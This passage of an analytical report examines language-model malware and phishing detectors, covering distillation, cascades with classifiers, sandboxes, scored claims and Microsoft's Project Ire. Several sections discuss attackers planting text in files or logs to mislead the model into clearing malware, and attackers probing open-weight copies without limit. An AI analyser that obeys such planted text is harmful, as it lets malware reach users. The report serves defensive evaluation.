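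Running the model in-house keeps the data private but requires expensive hardware. Goldenits and colleagues priced a suitable graphics processor at €27,000 to €39,000 in September 2025. The 9.6 million tokens in their experiment would have cost €31 with GPT-4o or €109 with GPT-4 Turbo. At those rates, buying the processor becomes cheaper than paying for either model after about 2.4 to 12 billion tokens, which is more than the 625 million to 3.6 billion they estimated for GPT-4-class models. That larger amount is roughly 600,000 to 3 million pages. One processor running Llama 3.3 70B takes 7.7 seconds per page, or about 11,000 pages a day, so it would process that many in about two to nine months. Ten million pages a day would take around 900 such processors, or fewer if each could work on several pages at once.

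Attackers can download most of the models that an operator can download for in-house analysis. If an organisation chooses an open-weight model for privacy, attackers can therefore run unlimited tests on an exact copy, although the organisation can still keep its prompt secret. Further training on the organisation's own data would make the public copy less exact.

### Training a small classifier to imitate a large one

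Operators can also use a large model once, to train a small one that does the daily work. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual training objective, which for one example is

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{hard}}\big(f_S(x),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{soft}}\big(f_S(x),f_T(x)\big).$$

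The first term penalises the student $f_S$ for disagreeing with the correct label $y$, and the second for disagreeing with the teacher $f_T$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) applies distillation to email. The teacher is MobileBERT, a language model designed for phones, which the paper describes as too demanding for everyday phishing detection. The student is a still smaller neural network. Distillation can also help with concept drift, because a teacher can label new samples for regular retraining, with no wait for human analysts.

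A student model may not inherit its teacher's robustness. A large model can draw on context, but a student that adds up word weights can only learn which words usually accompany the teacher's "phishing" label. It therefore has the same weakness as Lowd and Meek's filters. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* describes ways to pass on part of a teacher's robustness, such as training the student on attacked examples, but this works best if the teacher was also trained to be robust.

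Experiments in neighbouring fields give mixed results on whether small models are more brittle. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) tested network-traffic classifiers with about 101,000 parameters, distilled from a teacher with 2.3 million. The researchers planted a shortcut in the data, a feature that usually but not always predicted the right answer. The distilled students relied on it about twice as heavily as their teacher. Small models trained without a teacher did the same, so the loss of robustness seems to come from small size rather than from distillation. But as traffic drifted over 35 weeks, a student lost less of its ability to spot unfamiliar traffic than a group of models with 11.3 million parameters in total.

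*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its student models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe, matched their teachers on adversarial text despite being between 16 and about 2,000 times smaller. However, their false positive rates differed widely. A student with 500 million parameters flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, while a word-frequency classifier flagged 25.2%. All the students also had modest accuracy, so matching the teachers was not a very high standard.

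These studies don't involve malware or phishing, and no published test seems to run the same evasion attacks on a language-model analyser and its distilled student. Such a test would also need to include planted text. A word-weight student can't act on instructions or excuses in that text, but it could still learn the teacher's mistakes if planted text fooled the teacher on some of the training samples.

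Distillation can also change who has query access. A student model small enough to run on every customer's computer costs almost nothing per file and keeps private files on the machine, but an attacker can install it too and test files against it without limit.

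## Does combining language models with conventional detectors and sandboxes help?

An operator who adds a language model to a feature-based detector can let it raise alarms that the detector missed or cancel the detector's false alarms. Text planted by an attacker does much more damage if the model can cancel alarms, but using the model this way also costs less and produces fewer false alarms.

### Raising alarms or cancelling them

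Suppose a classifier catches 95% of malware and flags 0.1% of harmless files, while a language-model analyser catches 90% and flags 2%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is as likely to catch a file the classifier missed as any other malicious file. If either can flag a file, malware gets through only when both miss it, and the pair catches

$$1-(1-0.95)(1-0.90)=99.5\%.$$

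If the model can clear files that the classifier flagged, a file stays flagged only when both judge it malicious. The pair then catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of malicious files.

Suppose attackers plant text that cuts the model's detection rate to 20%. The figure is hypothetical, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in the *ALIBI* test, keeping only 4 of its 35 "malicious" verdicts.

| Arrangement | Malware caught, no attack | Malware caught, model attacked | Harmless files flagged |
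|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95% | 95% | 0.1% |
| Model alone | 90% | 20% | 2% |
| Either can flag | 99.5% | 96% | about 2.1% |
| Model can clear the classifier's alarms | 85.5% | 19% | 0.002% |

When either the language model or the classifier can raise an alarm, the attack lowers the pair's performance by 3.5 percentage points, but the pair still does slightly better than the classifier alone. If the language model can clear the classifier's alarms, an attacker can get past both by fooling only the language model.

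The last column shows why an operator might accept that risk. Among 100,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, the classifier alone raises 99 false alarms. Flagging every file that either detector flags raises about 2,077, nearly all from the model, while letting the model clear the classifier's alarms leaves about two. Reviewing only alarms also means the model processes about 1,050 files, whereas finding malware that the classifier missed means processing nearly all 100,000.

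Some of the gain from 95% to 99.5% comes from accepting more false alarms. An operator who can tolerate a 2.1% false positive rate could lower the classifier's threshold instead. The detection rate of Anderson and Roth's classifier rose from about 93% to over 98% when its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, though the files were easy to classify. A combination is worth the money only if it beats the classifier alone at the same false positive rate.

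The calculation also depends on the model and the classifier missing files independently, which is rarely exactly true. If the model misses every file that the classifier misses, a pair in which either can flag a file catches 95% instead of 99.5%. If the model can clear the classifier's alarms, the overlap matters less, because the pair catches between 85% and 90% whatever the overlap.

Packing is one reason the two kinds of detector make some of the same errors, since it hides a program's contents from both. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on code recovered from 600 Windows programs. Packers, protectors or installers hid the contents of 31% of all the programs and 44% of the malware that the models missed.

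A single change can weaken both detectors. Choi and colleagues wrote a false claim to mislead language models, and it also hid 10 of 39 malicious files from Windows Defender. If the classifier in the example lost the same proportion of its detections, its detection rate would fall from 95% to about 71%. If the model caught 20%, the pair would catch about 76% when an alarm from either is enough, and 14% when the model can clear the classifier's alarms. Defender is only a rough stand-in for a trained classifier, and Choi and colleagues do not report how many files escaped both Defender and Gemini.

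### Cascades

In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute scores every sample. It clears samples that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and passes the rest to the language model. The operator sets the thresholds to keep model calls within budget.

The results in *MARS* can be used to estimate the accuracy of a cascade, although Choi did not build one. His five-fact classifier was right about 98.0% of the 895 files it was most confident about and 71.0% of the other 300. The six language models were right about 84.0% to 94.0% of those 300. If the classifier had decided the 895 and a language model the 300, overall accuracy would have been between 94.5% and 97.0%, depending on the model. Each cascade would have been more accurate than the classifier alone (91.2%) and its own language model alone (85.9% to 96.2%), with a quarter of the model calls.

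The estimate is probably optimistic, because the classifier had trained on files from the same collection and would be less reliable on unfamiliar ones. An attacker also has some control over size, entropy and packing, which are three of the five facts. A malicious file that the classifier confidently clears never reaches the language model.

Cascades can also let the language model cancel alarms. In March, Cloudflare (2026) described one that checks the scripts running in the browsers of people visiting its customers' websites, 3.5 billion a day. A graph neural network, a classifier that learns from the structure of the code, examines every script, and its "benign" verdicts are final. If it flags a script, an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, reviews it and can overrule the alarm.

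Cloudflare reports that false positives fell from about 0.3% to about 0.1% of the traffic it analyses, or from roughly 10 million a day to 3.5 million. Counting each distinct script once, the rate fell from about 1.39% to 0.007%. The per-script rate is now so much lower than the traffic rate that the remaining false positives must come from a small number of very popular scripts, which staff could probably review by hand.

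Cloudflare gives no figure for the real attacks that the model cleared by mistake. It stores every script that the classifier flagged and audits the model's decisions later, so it may discover a mistake only after visitors have run the script. It plans to make the classifier more aggressive now that the model removes false alarms, but this will catch more attacks only if the model also labels them malicious. In Cloudflare's April study, seven language models caught on average 17.6% of malicious scripts over 3 MB, so a very long script might get past this pipeline even when the classifier flags it.

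Operators can limit the damage by letting the model clear only weak alarms. In the earlier example, suppose 70 of the classifier's 95 percentage points of detection come from high scores that the model can't overrule. The pipeline catches 92.5% without an attack and 75% under one, compared with 85.5% and 19% when the model can overrule every alarm. If nine out of ten false alarms have low scores, the 99 false alarms fall to about 12. These proportions are also invented, but they illustrate how an operator can keep most of the reduction in false alarms while limiting what the model can overrule.

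### A queue for the uncertain files

A language model can also act as the first filter and decide which files need a sandbox or a person. Sava and colleagues built a system in which a fixed formula picks about a tenth of a program's functions. For each one, the model notes what the code does, how suspicious it is, and the best innocent explanation. An agent can then read up to 30 more functions before a separate step returns a verdict of benign, malicious or suspicious. Suspicious files go to deeper analysis.

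On the 300 malicious test files, Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 195, marked 37 as suspicious and cleared 68. Sending the suspicious files to a perfect sandbox would raise the share caught to only 77%, because the 68 cleared files would not be tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro cleared only 10 malicious files, but it cleared only 100 of the 300 harmless ones, so the other 200 would have caused false alarms or extra analysis.

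Sava and colleagues then calculated the effect of using a second model to shorten the queue of suspicious files. GLM 5.2's queue held 103 files, about 62 of them malicious. Either Gemma 4 26B or Qwen 3.6 27B would have cut it to 25 files, but Gemma would have cleared one malicious file and Qwen 22. An operator who saw only the shorter queue could not tell these results apart. The best pair of models improved accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated runs of one model.

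Half of the test files were malicious, which makes the queues of suspicious files look more useful than they would be in practice. Of the files that Gemini 3.1 Pro marked as suspicious, 84% were malicious. If only 1% of incoming files were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 5% of the files in its queue would be malicious.

### What running a sample adds

Choi's sandbox ran each program for 60 seconds in a clean copy of a virtual machine with a simulated internet connection. It recorded the processes the program started, the files and settings it changed, and its attempts to use the network. The evidence builder then added these records to the static evidence for the model to read.

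Running a packed program in a sandbox can reveal behaviour that static evidence doesn't show, and that behaviour is hard to fake. Ransomware still has to encrypt files, whatever is in its header. Feature-based detectors benefit too, since software can count the encrypted files without a language model.

Choi tested sandbox evidence on only 20 selected programs with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The control received static evidence and decompiled code, an approximate reconstruction of the program's source. On Windows, adding sandbox records raised the number of malicious files flagged from five to all seven, and none of the three harmless files was flagged. On Linux, it lowered the number from six out of seven to five. A variant with an extra checking step flagged four out of seven without the records and six with them on both systems. Choi kept no reproducible rule for choosing the programs,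 so the figures can't be used to estimate how much sandboxes help in general. The tests typically took three to four minutes per file, whereas the same method took about 16 seconds on static evidence alone.

A sandbox is an expensive first step. *MalCVE* (2025) estimates that a language-model analysis costs about $0.03 per file, compared with $2 for CrowdStrike Falcon and $2.40 for ANY.RUN, both commercial services. The first figure covers only model fees, while the other two are retail prices that also cover machines, staff and profit. At those prices, having a model read a million files would cost $30,000, and sending 1% of them to ANY.RUN would cost another $24,000. Juraj Janosik, who leads AI work at ESET, argues in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* that some conventional layers may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. That is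 plausible for heuristics and reputation checks, but less obvious for sandboxes.

Malware can also hide its behaviour during analysis. Sava and colleagues point out that some programs recognise an analysis environment and others stall, so the recording may end before anything harmful happens. The log is then accurate but contains no malicious behaviour for a language model or classifier to detect. Choi's evidence builder distinguishes a run that failed or timed out from one that recorded nothing suspicious, and the prompt instructs the model not to treat missing evidence as proof that a program is harmless. This helps only if the run visibly fails or times out.

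Behaviour logs also contain text that the attacker chose, such as file and process names, command lines and web addresses. Planted text can therefore reach a model through a log as well as through the file. The planted-text experiments described so far used files, emails, pages or static evidence, so their success rates may not carry over to logs. A false claim should be less convincing beside a record of what the program did, but only if that record contradicts it. Logs that contain attack commands can also trigger refusals, as Hugging Face found.

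Long logs raise the problem of dilution again. Choi tested the effect of a large volume of unrelated material in the static evidence and found no clear change in the share of malware caught. But when the models gave labels directly, the share of harmless files they correctly cleared fell by 5.5 to 11.0 percentage points.

A majority vote, as in Saul and colleagues' Trident, can reduce the damage from one misled detector. Planted text probably affects only one of Trident's three detectors directly, the language model that reads sandbox reports. Suppose three independent detectors catch 95%, 90% and 90% of malware and flag 0.1%, 2% and 2% of harmless files. A majority vote catches 98.1% of malware and flags about 0.04% of harmless files. If an attack cuts one of the 90% detectors to 20%, the vote still catches 88.3%. That is a better balance than either two-detector arrangement, but it depends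 even more on the detectors being independent. Trident's detectors may all perform worse when a sample does nothing in the sandbox.

### Claims that fixed rules score

The more transparent method that Choi tried in *MARS* takes the final decision away from the language model, which only lists claims for a fixed formula to score. Each claim has one of eleven categories, such as "suspicious API usage" (calls to system functions that malware often uses) or "benign indicator", and a severity from 1 to 5. The total score is

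$$S=\sum_c w_{\text{type}(c)}\,m_{\text{severity}(c)},$$

where $w$ is the fixed weight of the claim's category and $m$ is a multiplier that rises with severity from 0.55 to 1.5.

For example, a suspicious function call (weight 2.2) at severity 4 (multiplier 1.25) adds 2.75. A network address (weight 1.0) at severity 3 (multiplier 1.0) adds 1.0, and a benign indicator (weight −1.5) at severity 3 subtracts 1.5, for a total of 2.25. A file counts as benign if its total is below a threshold, malicious if it is at least twice the threshold, and suspicious in between. Choi set the threshold separately for each model on 197 other files. The example file is suspicious at Qwen3.5's threshold of 1.75 but benign at Gemini 2.5 Flash's threshold of 6.1.

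He compared this method with asking for a label directly, using the same evidence from 1,195 Windows and Linux programs, half of them malicious. Suspicious and malicious labels both counted as alarms.

| Model | Accuracy, direct label | Accuracy, scored claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% | 73.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7% | 71.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7% | 90.6% |
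| Gemma 4 31B | 90.9% | 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8% | 86.1% |

The gaps, which range from 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points, exclude files for which either method gave no usable answer. Counting missing answers as errors lowers Qwen's result from 99.7% to 96.2%, but direct labels still do better for all six models.

With Gemini, scoring mainly reduced detection. On Windows programs, the share of malware it flagged fell from 99.3% to 57.7%, while the share of harmless files it cleared rose from 81.5% to 87.2%. The threshold doesn't explain the gap, because direct labels still led by 2.2 to 16.1 points when Choi used the correct answers to pick the best threshold for each model. Changing the category weights at random by up to 50% also made little difference on average. Scoring probably does worse because a sum ignores how claims fit together. A model asked for a label can treat two mild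 clues as strong evidence when they appear together, but the formula gives each clue a fixed weight regardless of the others.

The exception is Gemma 3 27B, one of the two models that the provider withdrew. When asked for a label, it flagged so many harmless files that scored claims were 16.3 points more accurate. Scoring may therefore help when a model produces many false alarms.

Removing evidence also reduced detection more with scored claims than with direct labels. Choi removed the fields that his fixed detection rules relied on and measured the change in the share of malware flagged, using the same three models and 182 programs as in his test of planted text. The share fell by 10.0 percentage points with direct labels and 29.2 with scored claims. With the rules alone, it fell from 34.1% to zero. He changed the stored evidence and not the programs, so this doesn't show how easily an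 attacker could hide the same clues in working malware. But it suggests that using a fixed formula brings back some of the brittleness of feature-based detectors.

The formula also doesn't protect against planted text, because the model still chooses the claims and their severity. It only limits how the model can turn them into a verdict.

The claims give an operator a record that can be rescored without calling a model again. Choi recalculated all 9,456 stored verdicts exactly, including 2,366 from the two withdrawn models. An operator who decides that a category deserves more weight can see which old verdicts would change. These choices matter a great deal, since two versions of the formula that Choi compared on the stored claims gave the same label in only 49.5% of cases.

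The claims also preserve more information than a verdict does. In a side experiment, a simple classifier identified the malware family of Windows programs correctly 44.2% to 57.9% of the time from the claims, and at most 13.7% of the time from the verdicts alone. It reached 61.1% from the original evidence, which an operator can store without paying for a model. Choi did not have experts check whether the claims were correct, so even a clear record of how the formula reached a score may rest on wrong claims.

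### An agent with reverse-engineering tools

Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a malware-analysis agent that lets a language model gather its own evidence. Automated tools first identify the file's type, its structure and the parts worth examining. Other software then maps the order in which the program can execute its instructions. The model works through the important functions one at a time and can call tools, including decompilers and a memory-analysis sandbox. It records each finding in a "chain of evidence" that a person can audit. Before the final report, it can call a validator that checks the report's claims against this record and draws on statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers.

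| Test | Precision | Malware caught (recall) | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 0.98 | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 hard files | 0.89 | 26% | 4% |

A driver is a program that gives the operating system access to hardware. The malicious drivers came from a public database, so the language models' training data may have included information about some of them. The hard files are a more demanding test because they appeared after the models' training data ended and Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify them.

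The figures for the hard files imply that a little over half of them, roughly 2,200, were malicious. Ire would have caught about 580 of these, missed about 1,640 and flagged about 70 harmless files. Its alarms were therefore quite reliable, but nearly half of the files it called benign were malicious. An operator could reasonably rely on Ire to flag such files as malicious, but not to clear them as safe.

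The drop in recall from 83% to 26% is also a reason not to assume that detectors miss files independently. The agent did much worse on files that Microsoft's other tools had failed on, although the two tests differed in other ways. If the model in the earlier example caught only 26% of what the classifier missed, adding it would raise detection from 95% to 96.3%, not 99.5%.

Sava and colleagues' experiments suggest one reason why an agent might raise reliable alarms yet miss so much. When their agent read more functions, it corrected its verdicts on 30 harmless files but changed 11 from right to wrong. On malicious files, it corrected 9 and changed 18 from right to wrong, a difference that could be chance. If the first functions an agent reads look innocent, it has no lead to follow. A validator has the same limit, because it can reject unsupported claims but can't supply missing evidence.

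In an example from Microsoft, Ire was analysing a tool that shuts down antivirus software and wrongly described one function as a defence against debugging. The validator marked the claim as unsupported, and Ire still correctly judged the file malicious. Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, says in Help Net Security's *Project Ire* that in several cases the agent disagreed with a human expert and turned out to be right. He doesn't say how many such cases there were, or how often the expert was right. In August 2026, Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still quoted the driver results and said that Ire "will ship" inside Defender, but gave no rates from daily use.

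A later Microsoft publication, *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, describes a variant of a backdoor (a program that gives attackers remote access) whose file contained text that could have misled Ire. On 28 May 2026, one of 72 security products on VirusTotal flagged the file. Ire classified it as malicious in a single run, using only decompiler-based tools, and a week later 7 of 70 products flagged it. Microsoft's researchers had searched for a file that matched a published description of the backdoor, so this one success does not show how often Ire detects malware.

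One function in the file had a name suggesting that it controlled a network driver, but its code only made the program start automatically with Windows. Ire reported the name as suspicious without claiming that the program intercepted traffic. The file also contained a sentence naming a known hacking group, and Microsoft warns that such text can bias a model's verdict. Because the text made a malicious file look more malicious, Ire could have reached the right verdict even if the text had influenced it. A file that falsely claimed to be harmless would have been a harder test.
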